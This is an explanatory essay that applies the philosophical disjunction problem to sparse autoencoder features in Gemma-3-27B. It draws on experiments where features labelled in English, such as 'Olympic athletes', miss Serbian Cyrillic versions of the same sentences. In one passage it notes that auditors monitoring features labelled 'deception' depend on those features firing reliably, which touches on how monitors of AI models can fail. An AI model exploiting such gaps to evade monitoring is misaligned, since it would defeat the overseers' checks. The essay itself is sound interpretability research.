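# The disjunction problem and when a model feature represents a concept

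## What a model feature is, how it gets a label, and what content means

The disjunction problem in the philosophy of mind concerns what fixes the content of a representation. Several kinds of thing can cause the same internal state, so a theory of content has to explain why the state represents one of them and not "this or that". The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave the problem its best-known form in 1984.

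The disjunction problem now arises in artificial intelligence, where interpretability researchers study the insides of language models, the programs that learn to predict text and that run chatbots. They find units that become active only on some inputs, call these units features, and give them short labels, such as "Olympic athletes". Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, found that features with such labels can respond to content in English and Russian but miss the same content in Serbian. The question is whether such a feature represents the concept on its label or something narrower.

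### From an activation vector to a few features

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, has 62 layers. After each layer, the model's state at a given token is a list of several thousand numbers, called the activation vector. Nobody can tell the topic of a text just by looking at these numbers. Many researchers work from the hypothesis that each vector is roughly a sum of a few meaningful directions from a very large set that the model uses.

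A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate, smaller network that learns to find such sums. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, describe the autoencoders that Google DeepMind released for every layer of the Gemma 3 models. The first half of the network, the encoder, takes the activation vector x and computes one score for each entry in a fixed dictionary:

sᵢ = wᵢ · x + bᵢ

Here wᵢ is a list of weights the network learned for entry i, and bᵢ is a learned constant. The score is high when x points in a direction that matches the weights. Each entry also has a learned threshold θᵢ. If the score exceeds the threshold, the entry's activation fᵢ equals the score; otherwise fᵢ is zero. Researchers say a feature "fires" when its activation is above zero. Otherwise, it is silent.

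A feature's activation jumps from zero to its full score once the score passes the threshold. In one layer of Gemma-3-27B, Karne measured a median threshold of about 339. A feature with that threshold has an activation of 340 when its score is 340, but zero when its score is 338. An activation of zero can therefore mean anything from no response at all to a response just under the threshold.

The second half of the network, the decoder, tries to rebuild the original vector from the features that fired. Each entry has its own direction dᵢ, and the reconstruction x̂ adds these directions up, each in proportion to its activation, together with a constant c:

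x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_M d_M

The number of entries M is the width of the dictionary. Training adjusts all the weights and thresholds so as to make the following quantity small:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of features that fire)

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction, the second penalizes having many active features, and λ sets their relative weight. In practice, McDougall and colleagues replaced the second term with a penalty for straying from a target number of active features, and added a penalty for features that fire very often. No term refers to Olympic athletes or any other concept. The network receives activation vectors from ordinary text and learns whatever dictionary reconstructs them with a low total penalty.

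Karne used dictionaries of 16,384 features, with a target of 10 to 20 active features. At layer 31, the autoencoder reduced the list of several thousand numbers at the last token of each test text to an average of about 22 active features. Feature 4327 is in the dictionary for layer 40.

The reconstruction is never perfect, and the leftover part, x − x̂, is activity in the model that no feature accounts for. The features also depend on the width chosen for the dictionary. McDougall and colleagues offer widths from about 16,000 to about a million, and they note that one broad feature in a narrow dictionary can split into several finer ones in a wider dictionary. Partly for this reason, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, warn against equating an inactive feature with absent information. The model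 may hold the information in a form that the feature does not pick up.

### How features get their labels

Training gives each dictionary entry a number but no label. There are too many entries for people to inspect, so researchers have language models write the labels. The best-known place to find them is Neuronpedia, an open-source platform that the engineer Johnny Lin created. Visitors can search more than 50 million features and other internal directions by label, or enter a text and see which ones activate.

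The procedure starts with a large body of text. For one of the Gemma-3-27B dictionaries, Neuronpedia lists 392,802 passages of 256 tokens each (about 100 million tokens) from the Pile, a mostly English collection. Software runs the passages through the model and the autoencoder and records where each feature fires most strongly. A language model then receives excerpts around these peaks and writes a short description of what they have in common. Neuronpedia's *np_acts-logits-general*, one of several labelling methods on the site, gives the language model 24 tokens around each peak, the token at the peak, and the ten output tokens that the feature promotes most.

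One feature in Gemma-2-9B, an older Google model, is active on 0.087 percent of tokens, and the tokens it promotes most include "Olympic", "Olympics" and "Games". Neuronpedia shows two labels for it, each from a different language model. They are "references to Olympic athletes and their achievements" and "references to Olympic Games and athletic competitions". Both are sensible summaries, but they are not equivalent, because a report on the cost of an Olympic stadium fits the second much better than the first.

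A feature's label also depends on what the labelling model is given. Neuronpedia's blog, *The Residual Stream*, describes a feature that an older method labelled "citation numbers" because it concentrated on the token where the feature fired. A newer method also listed the tokens that came right after each peak. All of them were the digit 8, and the newer method labelled the feature "say 8". A cruder failure appears on the page for *np_acts-logits-general*, where one recent label consists of several hundred words of the labelling model's unfinished working notes.

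Interpretability researchers and auditors nevertheless rely on labels to understand a model, check its behaviour and steer it, according to Karne. For instance, an auditor worried about deception might search the directory for that word and monitor the features that come up. This works only if those features respond to deception in whatever form it appears. Lamsiyah and colleagues treat a label as a hypothesis about a feature's behaviour, and they consider the evidence for it weak if it consists only of selected examples on which the feature fires. The usual labelling procedure starts from such examples.

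### Vehicle, content and misrepresentation

A statement about what a feature represents is different from a hypothesis about behaviour. Philosophers have a few terms for describing representation, which the low-fuel light on a car's dashboard illustrates. The lit lamp is the vehicle, the physical item that does the representing. Its content is that the fuel is low, so the lit lamp is correct if the fuel is low and incorrect if it isn't. The extension of the content is everything to which it applies, here every occasion on which the fuel really is low. If the float in the tank jams and the lamp lights up when the tank is full, the lamp misrepresents the fuel level.

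Content is more fine-grained than extension. "The tank is nearly empty" and "the car cannot go much further" apply on almost the same occasions, but they differ in content. An observer could not tell which of the two a car's fuel warning lamp represents from a record of when it lights up.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that interpretability researchers use the word "feature" for both sides of this distinction, sometimes meaning a component of the model and sometimes a property of the input, such as a curve or positive sentiment. McDougall and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by calling the learned directions "latents". For feature 4327, the vehicle is a dictionary entry with its direction and threshold, and "Olympic athletes" is a proposal about its content. Separating the two lets us ask whether the proposal is right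 and what would make it right.

The fuel light has content because engineers decided what it should indicate and drivers know the convention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* calls such meaning derived, and gives the percent sign and the red octagon of a stop sign as examples. A theory of content, as the term is used here, tries to explain underived meaning, so it cannot appeal to anyone's intentions. The philosopher Paul Grice, for example, proposed in 1948 that a speaker means something by an utterance if the speaker intends it to affect an audience through the audience's recognition of that intention. This may be correct as an account of communication, but an intention is itself about something, so the account explains the content of utterances using the content of intentions, which it leaves unexplained.

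With model features there is a more practical reason for the same rule. Google's engineers set out to build a model that predicts text, and nobody designed a unit for Olympic athletes. Only the labelling model has assigned this content to the feature, and it did so after training. If its label determined the content, no label could be wrong. Whatever makes "Olympic athletes" the right or wrong label must therefore lie in the feature's causes, history or effects. The conventions of human language may be part of the explanation as facts about the training texts, just as trees and predators are part of an explanation of animal perception, but they cannot directly give the feature its content.

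### Natural meaning and the loose sense of "representation"

Smoke in a forest means fire, and the spots on a child's skin mean measles, whether or not anyone interprets them. Philosophers call this natural meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that natural meaning cannot be false, because if smoke naturally means fire, there must be a fire. The sentence "Colleen currently has measles" means the same thing whether Colleen is ill or well, so it can be false. Thoughts can be false too, and a theory of content has to explain how a physical state can come to be about something that is not the case.

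Every firing of a feature has some natural meaning, because it indicates that the model has received one of the inputs that make the feature fire. But if an article about a chess champion also activates feature 4327, then the feature's firing does not naturally mean that the text is about an Olympic athlete. It means something broad enough to include the chess champion. Firing on the chess article is therefore not an error, since natural meaning covers whatever makes the feature fire.

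Much of machine learning uses the word "representation" in a similarly loose way. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) compares how several disciplines use the term. In the loosest sense, any internal state that carries information about something represents it, so activity in a network's hidden layers represents the input and a person's heart rate represents their level of excitement. This sense is adequate for many purposes, such as comparing how efficiently two networks encode the same data, but it provides no way to identify mistakes. Baker and colleagues imagine a person who puts on prism glasses that flip the image, then reaches to the left for an object on the right. We would naturally say that this person's visual system misrepresents where the object is. Yet it carries just as much information about the object's position as before, so measuring information alone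 would not reveal the error.

They contrast this with more demanding senses, which require that a state carry information the system could use for its goals, or that the system actually use the state. They do not hold that the demanding senses are right for every kind of research. But an auditor who trusts a label such as "deception" needs to know when the feature is wrong, and the loose sense is not enough for that.

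### Hits, misses and false alarms

Comparing a label with a feature's behaviour has four possible outcomes, because the labelled concept is either present in the text or absent, and the feature either fires or does not.

| | Labelled concept present | Labelled concept absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Feature fires** | Hit | False alarm |
| **Feature stays silent** | Miss | Correct silence |

A feature's miss rate is how often it fails to fire on texts that contain the concept, and its false-alarm rate is how often it fires on texts that don't. The two rates can vary independently. For example, a feature that fires on every text has a miss rate of zero but a false-alarm rate of 100%.

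Filling in the table requires first deciding what the label covers. One of Karne's test sentences for feature 4327 is about Maciej Krezel, a visually impaired skier. Skiers with impaired vision compete at the Paralympics, so the sentence belongs in the left-hand column if "Olympic athletes" is read broadly and in the right-hand column if it is read strictly. The classification also depends on which label is used. Karne retrieved two for this feature, "Olympic athletes" from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and "Olympic athletes and comebacks" from Google's Gemini Flash Lite. If the feature fired on a story about a singer's comeback, that would be a false alarm under the first label and arguably a hit under the second.

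The table compares a feature's behaviour with its label, and the label may be wrong about the content. A false alarm is a misrepresentation only if the feature has the content its label ascribes to it. A miss is harder to classify, because it might be a false report or no report at all. An unlit fuel light signals that there is enough fuel, so a burnt-out bulb can mislead the driver. It is less clear that an inactive feature represents the absence of anything, since more than 16,000 other features in the same dictionary are inactive at the same moment.

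Feature 4327 in layer 40 of Gemma-3-27B is labeled "Olympic athletes". Suppose it fires on a sentence about an Olympic athlete in one language but not on a faithful translation into another. Has the feature failed to fire on something its content includes, or is its content something narrower than "Olympic athletes" that the translation lacks?

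## The Serbian experiments on features and their labels

A faithful translation still changes many things, including the words, the grammar and often the emphasis. If a feature fires on a sentence but not on its translation, any of these changes could be responsible. Serbian allows a cleaner comparison because a sentence can change alphabet while keeping the same words and grammar. Speakers routinely write the language in both Cyrillic and Latin letters, as Albury-Garcés notes in *Metadiscourse and metalinguistic talk about script choice in Serbia* (2024), and a fixed table converts one into the other. The Cyrillic name for Poland, Пољска, becomes Poljska, with the pair lj in place of the single letter љ.

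This conversion preserves all the information in the text. Romanization, the conversion of other scripts into Latin letters, generally loses some, because several native symbols can turn into the same Latin letters and a reader then cannot recover the original spelling (*One Script Instead of Hundreds?*, 2026).

To a language model, however, the two versions of a Serbian sentence are very different inputs. *One Language, Two Scripts* (Karne, March 2026), which preceded the study on labels, reports that they share no tokens. A feature that responds to particular tokens would therefore fire on only one version, while one that responds to what the sentence is about should fire on both.

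### Overlap between sets of features

For the March study, Karne assembled 30 triplets of short sentences. Each triplet has an original, a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence, all written in English, Serbian Latin and Serbian Cyrillic. Google Translate produced the Serbian, and a language model checked it. Karne ran the sentences through five Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and recorded which features fired at the final token in three or four layers of each model.

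The Jaccard index measures how similar two such sets of active features are. For sets A and B, it is the number of features in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If two texts each activate 20 features and share 15 of them, 25 different features are active in total, and the index is 15/25, or 0.6. The index ranges from 0 for sets with nothing in common to 1 for identical sets.

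Averaged over the five models, feature overlap between the two scripts was 0.58 for the same sentence, 0.47 for a paraphrase, and 0.28 for unrelated Serbian sentences. The results depended heavily on model size. In the 27-billion-parameter model, the overlap across scripts was 0.65 for the same sentence and 0.21 for unrelated ones. In the smallest model, the figures were 0.50 and about 0.42, so most of the overlap had little to do with what the sentence was about. Switching scripts also changed the features more than paraphrasing did in the smallest model, but less than paraphrasing did in the three largest.

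Thirty short, machine-translated sentences are limited evidence for conclusions about meaning. Karne's June study, *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, uses 300 sentences from FLORES+, a collection of professionally translated news, textbook and travel sentences. Each sentence appears in English, Russian, Serbian Cyrillic and Serbian Latin, and each version has a paraphrase and a random partner (an unrelated sentence of similar length), for a total of 3,600 texts. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the English paraphrases and translated them into Russian and Serbian. Two native speakers of each language then checked whether the paraphrases kept the meaning and sounded natural. They accepted 96.0 percent of the English paraphrases, 90.7 percent of the Russian and 70.7 percent of the Serbian, and corrected the rest, typically by changing one to three words.

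The table gives the average overlap across all 62 layers of Gemma-3-27B. The last column converts each figure into the number of features two texts would share if each activated 22, which is about the average at layer 31.

| What differs | Texts compared | Mean overlap | Shared features out of 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script | Serbian Cyrillic and Serbian Latin | 0.73 | about 19 |
| Wording | English original and English paraphrase | 0.66 | about 17 |
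| Language | Serbian Cyrillic and Russian | 0.50 | about 15 |
| Script, language and wording | English original and Russian paraphrase | 0.39 | about 12 |
| All of these and meaning | English original and unrelated Russian sentence | 0.13 | about 5 |

An English sentence and a Russian paraphrase share more than twice as many features as unrelated sentences do, although they have little in common except their content. Some features must therefore respond to what a text is about. But they may respond only to its general topic, because the randomly paired sentences used for comparison differ in topic as well as in exact meaning. The study includes no pairs with the same topic but different meanings, such as a report of a skier's victory and a report of the same skier's defeat, which might activate nearly the same features. This matters less for a label like "Olympic athletes", which names a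 topic.

Research on romanized text appears to give the opposite result. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) compared texts in languages such as Hindi and Chinese with romanized versions of the same texts, using Llama and Gemma models with up to 9 billion parameters. The overlap between the two versions was typically below 0.3, and between romanized text and English it was close to zero.

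The two results concern different units. Verma and colleagues estimated how often each neuron or autoencoder feature was active in each language, and kept only those whose activity was concentrated in one language. This excludes any feature that responds to a topic equally in many languages. When they took the neurons specific to native-script Hindi in a small Llama model and replaced their activity with the average for English text, the model switched to fluent English. These neurons seem to help determine which language the model writes, so we would expect them to depend on script. The larger models also translated romanized text fairly well despite the low overlap, so a model can process the same content through different units.

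In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers to detect grammatical properties, such as number, gender and tense, from two models' activity on text in 23 languages. For each property and language, they selected the 32 autoencoder features that most influenced the classifier. The sets selected for the same property in different languages overlapped by up to 50 percent, and one feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that have grammatical gender.

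Brinkmann and colleagues also tested the shared features by removing them. In Llama-3-8B, removing every feature that mattered in at least two languages reduced the classifiers' average performance to 61 percent. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features reduced it to 64 percent, so the classifiers relied mostly on a small group of features in many languages. A feature could therefore track one concept across languages. But a model has much less opportunity to learn a shared feature for Olympic athletes, a rare subject, than for singular and plural forms, which occur in nearly every text.

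### How often labelled features miss Serbian

Overlap between sets does not show whether any single label is right, so Karne also looked for cases where a feature fired on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase. Since these texts differ in script, language and wording, Karne treats firing on both as strong evidence that the feature tracks content. Neuronpedia had labels for four layers of Gemma-3-27B. A language model sorted the labels and discarded about a third of the ones Claude Sonnet had written, mostly because they described spelling, script or specific tokens. This left 6,843 pairs of a feature and a sentence, involving 2,286 features.

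For each pair, Karne checked whether the feature also fired on four other versions of the sentence. The table shows how often it did not.

| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian Latin | Serbian Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

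From layer 16 to layer 53, the miss rate for English halves, while the rates for both Serbian versions rise. The choice of script makes no measurable difference at layer 16, but at layer 53 misses are 1.35 times as frequent in Cyrillic as in Latin (95 percent confidence interval 1.23 to 1.48). The gap appears in every group of topics Karne examined, and it remains when Google's Gemini writes the labels or when the sorting step is left out. It also appears in the Gemma 3 models with 1 billion and 12 billion parameters. Karne repeated the overlap measurements on a Llama model but not the test of labels, so the label failures may be specific to Gemma.

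Even at layer 53, the features fired on about two-thirds of the Serbian Cyrillic versions of sentences that had activated them in English and Russian, a miss rate of 34.6 percent. By comparison, they failed to fire on 96.3 percent of unrelated Serbian Cyrillic sentences. At layer 40, they fired on about three-quarters of the Cyrillic versions. The Cyrillic miss rate exceeded half only in the 1-billion-parameter model, where it reached 58.2 percent at the deepest layer tested.

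Karne considers the Serbian failures a conservative estimate for features in general, because every feature in the pool had already responded to the same content in two languages. But this selection also favours English over Serbian. A feature's response varies somewhat between versions of a sentence, and the pool includes only cases where the feature responded strongly enough to both the English original and the Russian paraphrase. An English paraphrase resembles the English original more than a Serbian translation does, so it benefits more from the selection. If Karne had selected features that fire on Serbian, the Serbian miss rates would probably have been lower and the English ones higher. The gap between 7.3 and 34.6 percent therefore partly reflects the choice of starting languages.

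The comparison between the two Serbian scripts is much safer. Neither Serbian version influenced the selection, which used one text in Latin script and one in Cyrillic. If anything, selecting on Russian should have favoured Serbian Cyrillic, because Russian is a related language with nearly the same alphabet.

A larger problem is that the labelled concept is sometimes missing from the sentence. Karne inspected 60 of the misses by hand and found that 92 percent of the labels were at least partly accurate for the texts that activated the feature most. But the labelled concept was clearly present in only 42 percent of the missed sentences, and at least partly present in 58 percent. For example, a feature labelled "emergency preparedness" fired on the English version of a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands but missed the Cyrillic version, and neither version has much to do with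 emergency preparedness.

In such a case, the feature's silence on the Cyrillic text matches its label, and its firing on the English and Russian texts is a false alarm. Karne's miss rate therefore measures whether a feature responds consistently to different versions of a sentence, whatever it is responding to. A strict miss rate would count only texts that contain the labelled concept. The hand check was small, and Karne did it alone, knowing which script each feature had missed, so the percentages are rough. They still suggest that many labels don't describe what makes the feature fire, even in English.

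### Serbian in the training data

Karne suggests that features are less reliable for text that was rare in the model's training data. In Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, English is the main language of about 40 to 45 percent of pages, Russian of 6 to 7 percent, and Serbian of about 0.2 to 0.27 percent. Karne relies on an estimate that about 70 percent of Serbian usage is in Latin script and 30 percent in Cyrillic. The miss rates rise as the text becomes rarer, with English lowest and Serbian Cyrillic highest.

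The estimate for the scripts is weak evidence, however. It comes from RNIDS's *Cyrbusters panel debate held* (2016), a report by Serbia's internet domain registry on a public discussion. The report applies the 70:30 ratio to "the Serbian market" without giving a source. In the March study, Karne had instead assumed that people use the two scripts about equally often, and that any large training corpus therefore contains the same concepts in both. Neither figure was measured on the text that Google used to train Gemma.

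If the 70:30 ratio held for web pages, Serbian Cyrillic would make up 0.06 to 0.08 percent of them, and English pages would be about 500 to 750 times as common. The effective gap between the scripts could be even wider than 70:30. According to RNIDS, social networks often classify Serbian in Latin script as Croatian or Bosnian. Both languages are very close to Serbian and are usually written in Latin letters, so training on them helps a model with Serbian Latin more than with Serbian Cyrillic.

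However, many people type Serbian Latin without its special letters, writing s for š and c for č. RNIDS's *Cyribusters 2 dispels excuses for not using Cyrillic script* calls this "shorn" Latin. Karne's transliterated sentences contain all the special letters, so they are more formal than much of what people write online. A model may therefore have been trained on less of this kind of text than the overall share of Latin script suggests.

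Rarity in training also does not by itself explain why the gap between the scripts is absent at layer 16 and large at layer 53, since every layer was trained on the same texts. Karne speculates that early layers respond more evenly to different versions of a sentence and that later layers respond mainly to the versions most common in training, but has not tested this.

### The evidence on feature 4327

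One of Karne's examples is feature 4327, which at layer 40 fired on the English, Russian and Serbian Latin versions of a sentence about "Poland's visually impaired skier Maciej Krezel", but not on the Serbian Cyrillic version. Neither the language nor the alphabet alone can explain this, because the feature fired on Serbian in Latin letters and on Russian in Cyrillic letters.

Krezel finished eighth in the downhill for visually impaired skiers at the 2018 Winter Paralympics, according to the International Paralympic Committee's *Alpine Skiing at the Pyeongchang 2018 Paralympic Winter Games* (2018). If "Olympic athletes" excludes Paralympians, the feature should not have fired on any of the four versions, but it fired on all except the Cyrillic one.

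Karne recorded activations only at the final token, so the experiment may not have captured earlier activity. The final token is a reasonable place to compare whole sentences, because a language model processes text from left to right and has the full sentence available only at the end. But Neuronpedia's labels come from the places where a feature fires most strongly, which can be anywhere in a passage. Feature 4327 could have fired at the Cyrillic word for "skier" and stopped before the end of the sentence, and Karne would have counted this as a miss.

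Serbian Cyrillic also requires the most tokens. The original sentences average 45 tokens in Serbian Cyrillic, 39.5 in Serbian Latin, 36 in Russian and 26 in English, so a word in the middle of a sentence is usually further from the final token in Serbian Cyrillic. Karne found that differences in token count explain only about 3 percent of the variation in overlap between the Serbian scripts, but that analysis covered whole sets of features, not the misses of individual features. Karne also tried combining activations from all tokens, but the resulting overlap measures did not cleanly separate related texts from unrelated ones.

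The activation threshold can also turn a small difference into a miss. At layer 31, 11.6 percent of active features were within 10 percent of their threshold, so a slightly weaker response would have counted as inactive. The typical active feature was at 1.67 times its threshold, so the threshold probably accounts for only some of the misses. Another feature may also have fired in place of 4327 on the Cyrillic sentence, which Karne suggests but did not examine.

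A single sentence also doesn't show how feature 4327 behaves on Serbian Cyrillic in general. Only 22 of the 300 test sentences are about sports. At layer 40, the pool contains 2,143 pairs for 796 features. That is fewer than three sentences per feature on average, too few to estimate a miss rate for each one. Some features have the reverse pattern. Feature 8424 in the same layer, labeled "diseases and conditions", fired on the English, Russian and Serbian Cyrillic versions of a sentence about infectious diseases but missed the Serbian Latin version.

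The average miss rate of 25.9 percent for Serbian Cyrillic at layer 40 could result from very different behaviour by individual features. Every feature might miss about a quarter of the relevant Cyrillic sentences, in which case a label such as "Olympic athletes" could still be accurate even though the feature detects them imperfectly. Or about a quarter of the features might never respond to Serbian Cyrillic while the rest always do, and those that never respond would be much better candidates for having a narrower content than their labels.

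## The disjunction problem, for extra causes and for missing ones

Philosophers usually discuss the disjunction problem for states with too many causes, such as an idea of a horse that a cow can also trigger. Feature 4327 raises the opposite difficulty, because it did not activate on one version of a sentence that its label seems to cover. The standard argument about extra causes needs a further premise to apply to missing ones.

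### Fodor's argument about extra causes

Fodor (1984), in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*, stated the argument with letters: situations of kinds S and T both cause a symbol R. Boghossian, in *Naturalizing Content*, gives a version with a horse and a cow. Suppose that a certain state of a person's brain becomes active when the person sees a horse. One dark night the person mistakes a cow for a horse, and the same state becomes active. The argument then runs as follows:

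1. A state represents whatever reliably causes it.
2. Horses reliably cause this state, and so do cows on dark nights.
3. The state therefore represents "horse or cow on a dark night".
4. A state misrepresents something only if its content does not apply to that thing.
5. "Horse or cow on a dark night" applies to the cow.
6. The state therefore did not misrepresent the cow.

Any other cause we would like to call a mistake becomes part of the content in the same way, so the state can never be wrong. Requiring the cause to be reliable does not help much. In *Covariance II*, Robert Cummins points out that if a cat once makes someone think of a dog, we can describe the occasion in enough detail that a cat would reliably have this effect whenever the same circumstances recurred. Some mistakes are also systematic, as when a person always takes shrews for mice.

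The main families of theories avoid the conclusion by changing the premise that a state represents whatever reliably causes it. Many informational theories count only the causes that operate in favourable conditions or during learning. Fodor's later theory of asymmetric dependence counts only the cause on which the others depend. In teleosemantics, content depends on function. *Teleological Functionalism*, a dissertation on such theories, describes a state's content as "what should have caused it". Use-based theories hold that a state's effects help determine its content. Someone who uses "representation" loosely, for any state that carries information, can accept that there are no errors.

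### Why normal conditions are not enough

The most obvious repair is to count only causes under normal conditions. People rarely mistake a cow for a horse at close range in daylight, so if those conditions are normal, the state represents horses, and it is mistaken when a cow causes it at night. But we then need to say what makes conditions normal. Fodor compares a thermometer with a coin in his pocket. The height of the thermometer's column represents the air temperature, and a vacuum in the tube is one of the normal conditions. The coin's diameter varies with both his body temperature and the air temperature. We could hold either temperature fixed and say that the diameter represents the other, and nothing about the coin favours either choice. The thermometer is different only because people made it to measure air temperature.

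The same difficulty arises for a language model. We could call conditions normal for a feature when the text is in a language that was common in training. English is far more common on the web than Russian, and Russian far more common than Serbian, but this ordering doesn't show where normal conditions end. Counting Russian as normal and Serbian as abnormal would fit many of the results, but we would be choosing the boundary to fit them.

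Even an agreed list of normal conditions leaves two questions open. The first is whether the conditions are part of the content. If only horses in good light cause the state, it might represent horses or horses-in-good-light. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this point with a state that means either "dog" or "dog under normal conditions". The second question is what the state represents when conditions aren't normal. Fodor imagines wood-boring insects adding extra rings to a tree, whose rings normally correspond to years of growth. Under normal conditions, the rings would have represented the tree's age. It doesn't follow that the rings the insects made misrepresent its age, because they might represent the insects' damage, or nothing.

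Boghossian adds that normal conditions don't exclude every unwanted cause. Thinking about horses can lead a person to think about cows, even when no cow is present and nothing is wrong with the person. Something similar could happen in a language model. The question "Who first ran a mile in under four minutes?" doesn't mention an Olympic athlete, but the answer, Roger Bannister, was one. If feature 4327 fired on this question, neither the text nor the model would be abnormal.

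Boghossian also imagines a substance that behaves differently from water only in gravity so intense, like that inside a black hole, that nobody could survive long enough to measure the difference. This substance would make us think "water" in every situation where water does, so no conditions we could be in would separate the two. Yet the word "water" does not refer to both. A more ordinary version of this problem arises for language models, because a well-written report about an invented Olympic athlete can contain nothing that distinguishes it from a report about a real one. Restricting the conditions under which the model reads would therefore not make a feature fire only for real athletes.

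Fodor concluded in 1984 that distinguishing normal from abnormal causes requires some notion of purpose, and that the purpose could be natural, like that of an organ. He also accepted a serious drawback of this view, that a state cannot misrepresent anything when circumstances are normal.

### The argument about missing causes

The content in Fodor's main argument, "horse or cow on a dark night", is broader than "horse", while "horses in good light" is narrower. The Serbian results also suggest a narrower content. If a feature fires on Olympic athletes in English and Russian but not in Serbian, perhaps it represents only "Olympic athletes, in English or Russian".

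Karne describes the results in two ways, one for each possibility. The first is that a label may name the right concept but omit the range over which the feature tracks it. On this description, English and Russian are conditions under which the feature works. The second is that what the features encode is "narrower than its labels suggest", which makes the restriction part of the feature's content.

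The premise in Fodor's argument, that a state represents whatever reliably causes it, can only broaden the content, so it doesn't support the narrower one. Excluding Serbian texts requires the converse premise, that a state represents something only if that thing reliably causes it. Most accounts of content don't require every instance of a concept to trigger the state that represents it. If a person overlooks a horse on a distant hill, we don't conclude that their concept of horses covers only nearby ones.

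Fodor included such a requirement when he described the simplest causal theory in 1987: "all and only instances of the property cause tokenings of the symbol" (quoted in Cummins). Cummins explains why a causal theorist might want the word "all". If some cats never trigger a state, then judging by the causal facts alone, the state seems to represent only the cats that do, such as black-and-white ones. One could reply that every cat would trigger the state if it had a fair chance, but a fair chance requires that the person pay attention and draw the right conclusions from what they know. It is difficult to explain this without relying on the content of the person's thoughts. We would face the same task in saying when a sentence in Serbian Cyrillic gives feature 4327 a fair chance to fire.

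In *Disjunction and Distality*, Roche and Sober express the difference between "all" and "only" with two probabilities. Let B mean that the vehicle is active and X that a proposed content applies. One simple theory requires Pr(X | B) = 1, which means that the content applies whenever the vehicle is active. False alarms violate this condition. Another theory requires Pr(B | X) = 1, which means that the vehicle is active whenever the content applies. Misses violate this one.

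Imagine a feature that fires on 100 texts in a collection, of which 90 are about Olympic athletes and 10 are about chess champions. The collection contains another 30 texts about Olympic athletes, all in Serbian Cyrillic, on which the feature is silent. For the content "Olympic athletes", the probabilities are:

Pr(X | B) = 90/100 = 0.90

Pr(B | X) = 90/120 = 0.75

Broadening the content to include chess champions raises Pr(X | B) to 1, and excluding Serbian Cyrillic from "Olympic athletes" raises Pr(B | X) to 1. If we make both changes, the feature becomes infallible. We could do this for any feature by adding to its content whatever makes it fire and removing everything else, so a perfect fit is poor evidence that we have found the content.

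Missing causes can narrow the content even without a requirement about "all" instances. If the feature never fires on Serbian Cyrillic, then Pr(X | B) is the same for "Olympic athletes" and for "Olympic athletes, except in Serbian Cyrillic", so we need another rule to choose between them. According to Fodor's summary, the philosopher Fred Dretske held in 1981 that a state's content is the most specific information it carries about its object. This rule favours the content with the exception.

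The content we assign to a feature affects which of its responses are errors. The table below shows this for feature 4327, assuming that it also fires on an English article about a chess champion.

| Text | Response | If the content is "Olympic athletes" | If it is "Olympic athletes or chess champions" | If it is "Olympic athletes, except in Serbian Cyrillic" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess champion, English | Fires | False alarm | Hit | False alarm |
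| Olympic athlete, Serbian Cyrillic | Silent | Miss | Miss | Correct silence |
| Olympic athlete, Serbian Cyrillic | Fires | Hit | Hit | False alarm |

If we broaden a feature's content to include whatever caused a false alarm, the false alarm becomes a hit, which is why Fodor's argument threatens the possibility of error. We can also narrow the content to exclude a case the feature missed, so that its inactivity in that case counts as correct. But this removes an error only if the miss was an error to begin with.

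The last row creates a problem for the narrower content. A feature that represents Olympic athletes except in Serbian Cyrillic is wrong whenever it fires on an Olympic athlete in Serbian Cyrillic. The features that Karne tested at layer 40 fired on about three-quarters of the Cyrillic versions. If feature 4327 resembles the average, it would fire on most Cyrillic sentences about Olympic athletes, and under the narrower content all of these apparent successes would be false alarms. We could avoid this by excluding only the sentences that the feature misses, but then the content would be little more than a record of when the feature fired. The narrower content is much more plausible for a feature that never fires on Serbian Cyrillic.

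### Whether silence has content

A miss is a misrepresentation only if the feature's inactivity represents the absence of the concept. Zero can be a meaningful reading. Fodor's example is a voltmeter that reads zero, which means there is no voltage across its terminals. If the terminals are corroded, the reading is false. A feature's activation is also a number, so one could argue that zero is its lowest reading.

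A feature also carries information when it doesn't fire. Suppose one text in 1,000 is about an Olympic athlete, and a feature fires on 75 percent of those texts and on no others. When the feature doesn't fire, the probability that the text is about an Olympic athlete falls from 0.1 percent to about 0.025 percent. Later parts of the model could use this. For example, a unit might be active by default and switch off only when the "Olympic athletes" direction is present, so the absence of that direction would affect the output.

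But something can carry information without representing anything in the sense that allows mistakes, and features differ from voltmeters in ways that count against treating their silence as a representation. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), as in the autoencoders for Gemma, a silent feature adds nothing to the reconstruction of the model's activity, so the reconstruction would be the same if the dictionary lacked that feature. If silence represented absence, the dictionary would represent thousands of absences at every token, such as the absence of infectious diseases and the absence of political leaders.

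The zero is also partly a result of the measurement, because the autoencoder, not the language model, applies the threshold below which the activation is zero. The model's own activity on the Cyrillic sentence might point weakly in the direction of feature 4327, with no sharp change at that threshold.

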